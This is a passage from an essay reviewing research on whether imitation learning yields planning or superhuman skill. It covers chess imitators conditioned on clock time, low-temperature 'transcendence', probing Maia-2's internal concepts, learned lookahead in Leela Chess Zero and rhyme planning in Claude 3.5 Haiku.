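Much as in Krueger's example, a chess imitator can miss a human limit if its input doesn't include how much time a player has left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on human games. One was given both players' clock times and how quickly they had been moving, and the other was given neither.

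People play chess much worse when they are short of time. Dziwniel and Lu measured this by comparing each move with the engine's best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The average human move lost 60 centipawns when more than half the time was left and 136 when less than 5% was left. With less than 5% left, the network without a clock lost about 15 centipawns less per move than people did, while the network with a clock was within 1.4 centipawns of the human average.

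Dziwniel and Lu checked that the clock itself made the difference by changing only the time given to the network. In positions where people were almost out of time, the people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network given the correct clock on 11.4%, and the network without a clock on 9.5%. When the clock given to the first network showed plenty of time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

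This is the clearest case here of an imitator that is too good because it has missed a human limit. But the network without a clock also played worse than people who had plenty of time. It had learned something like the average effect of time pressure and applied it everywhere. So an imitator that lacks information about a limit doesn't behave as if there were no limit, provided that the limit affects the recorded behaviour it learns from.

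Developers can also accidentally remove a human limit from the training data. Maia-3's training data left out all moves after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, so it had no examples of people in serious time trouble. On a new test set, a larger network by Dziwniel and Lu was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 under Maia-3's own test conditions, but its lead grew to 4.9 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. Dziwniel and Lu didn't measure whether Maia-3 played too well in those positions, though it seems likely. Even so, an imitator trained only on people with time to think should play like them, which is still very different from playing like an engine.

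### How imitators surpass the people they copy

An imitator can also do better than its demonstrators without learning to plan better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They proved that this can happen when the network samples its moves at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely actions even likelier. If the imitator gives action a the probability q(a), then at temperature T it plays a with probability proportional to

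q(a)^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the imitator behaves exactly as it predicts people would. Suppose that players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of five mistakes, each 12% of the time. At T = 0.25, the imitator plays the best move 96% of the time, because a lower temperature favours the most common move and the players' mistakes are split among five others.

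This is a mild form of the shift towards optimality that Krueger predicted. The imitator still does what people were trying to do, but with fewer slips. This doesn't require a new goal, a longer time horizon or even a planner. But the system is no longer an imitator in the strict sense, because it doesn't reproduce the probabilities of human behaviour.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share. If 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the imitator at T = 0.25 plays the best move only about 16% of the time. Averaging does remove careless moves, but it can't supply calculations that the network is unable to do. These limits probably explain why Jacob and colleagues found that, at low temperatures, the weakest Maia models seemed to play better than the people they imitated, while the strongest one didn't, except in very fast games, where players have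 little time to calculate.

People also mostly share the limits that protect us from a ruthless imitator. For example, almost every receptionist simply cancels an appointment when asked. Lowering the sampling temperature makes an imitator even more likely to do the same, and even less likely to invent a penalty. Averaging therefore makes the imitator less like Krueger's optimal planner with respect to rare and drastic actions.

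A 2025 follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, called this averaging "skill denoising" and distinguished it from two other ways an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. In skill selection, the imitator copies whichever person is best at the task. If one receptionist is good with insurance forms and another with nervous patients, an imitator of the two could be good with both. In skill generalisation, the imitator combines what different people know to do something that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of linked facts, and found that some kinds of diversity in the data help an imitator surpass its sources.

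Skill generalisation is the most relevant to Krueger's worry, because an imitator that combined many people's knowledge might form plans that no single person could, though still for the sort of aims that people have. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings, so it is hard to judge how much of a large language model's ability each effect explains.

An imitator may also represent more about a position than its moves show. Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, uses one network to imitate players of all ratings. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating a beginner but finds the best move when imitating an expert. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whichever rating the network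 was imitating, so Maia-2 still represents the threat a beginner overlooks when it plays like one.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, separately for each concept. When the network was set to imitate the weakest players, this raised how often it chose the best move in such positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. That seems to support Cohen and Hutter's "messy" idea that a good model of a person may be only a small edit away from a much more capable one. But a layer retrained for one concept usually made the network worse at positions involving the others, so the edit didn't uncover a general expert. The concepts also describe the current board, such as whether a piece is threatened, and recognising them is different from planning several moves ahead.

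### Planning that training produced

The best evidence that imitation can produce a planner comes from networks trained to imitate a planner. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine whose network learns to predict the moves chosen by its own tree search. As Monroe and colleagues note, Jenner and co-authors found evidence in 2024 that such a network had learned to look ahead without being programmed to. This is the kind of result we would expect if Krueger's first step is correct, though the network was imitating a search program rather than a person.

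Evidence of planning is weaker in networks that imitate people. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled small parts of Maia-3 one at a time to see which affected its moves. As the rating it was imitating rose from 700 to 2500, the important parts were found deeper in the network. The shift was about 0.9 of a layer, out of eight, for a knight move that attacks the king and queen together. Litman compares this with a finding that human players plan further ahead as they improve. But the important parts also shifted deeper for blunders and quiet moves, and the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, although a planner should have more to do when the checkmate is further away.

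Language models seem to plan over short stretches of text. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended with "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had apparently chosen the last word first and then written a line to lead up to it.

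Picking a rhyme in advance is a planning computation, although a very small one. It fits Christiano's idea that models optimise because they imitate people, since poets often pick the rhyme first and a good predictor of poetry has to allow for that. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after learning to predict text, so the study doesn't show that imitation alone produced the planning. Planning a rhyme is also very different from choosing predictions for their effects on the world.

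A network that imitates an optimiser may also be worse at optimising than the original. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

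Krueger's planner would mostly show bias, or consistent error, because an imitator that lacked one human limit would make the same kind of error whenever that limit mattered. Hägele and colleagues found that leading models' failures became more erratic the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, but a model whose failures are mostly erratic could still fail to reproduce the same human limit every time. The effect of model size on how erratic the failures were also varied between experiments, so there is no clear trend to extend to much more capable imitators.
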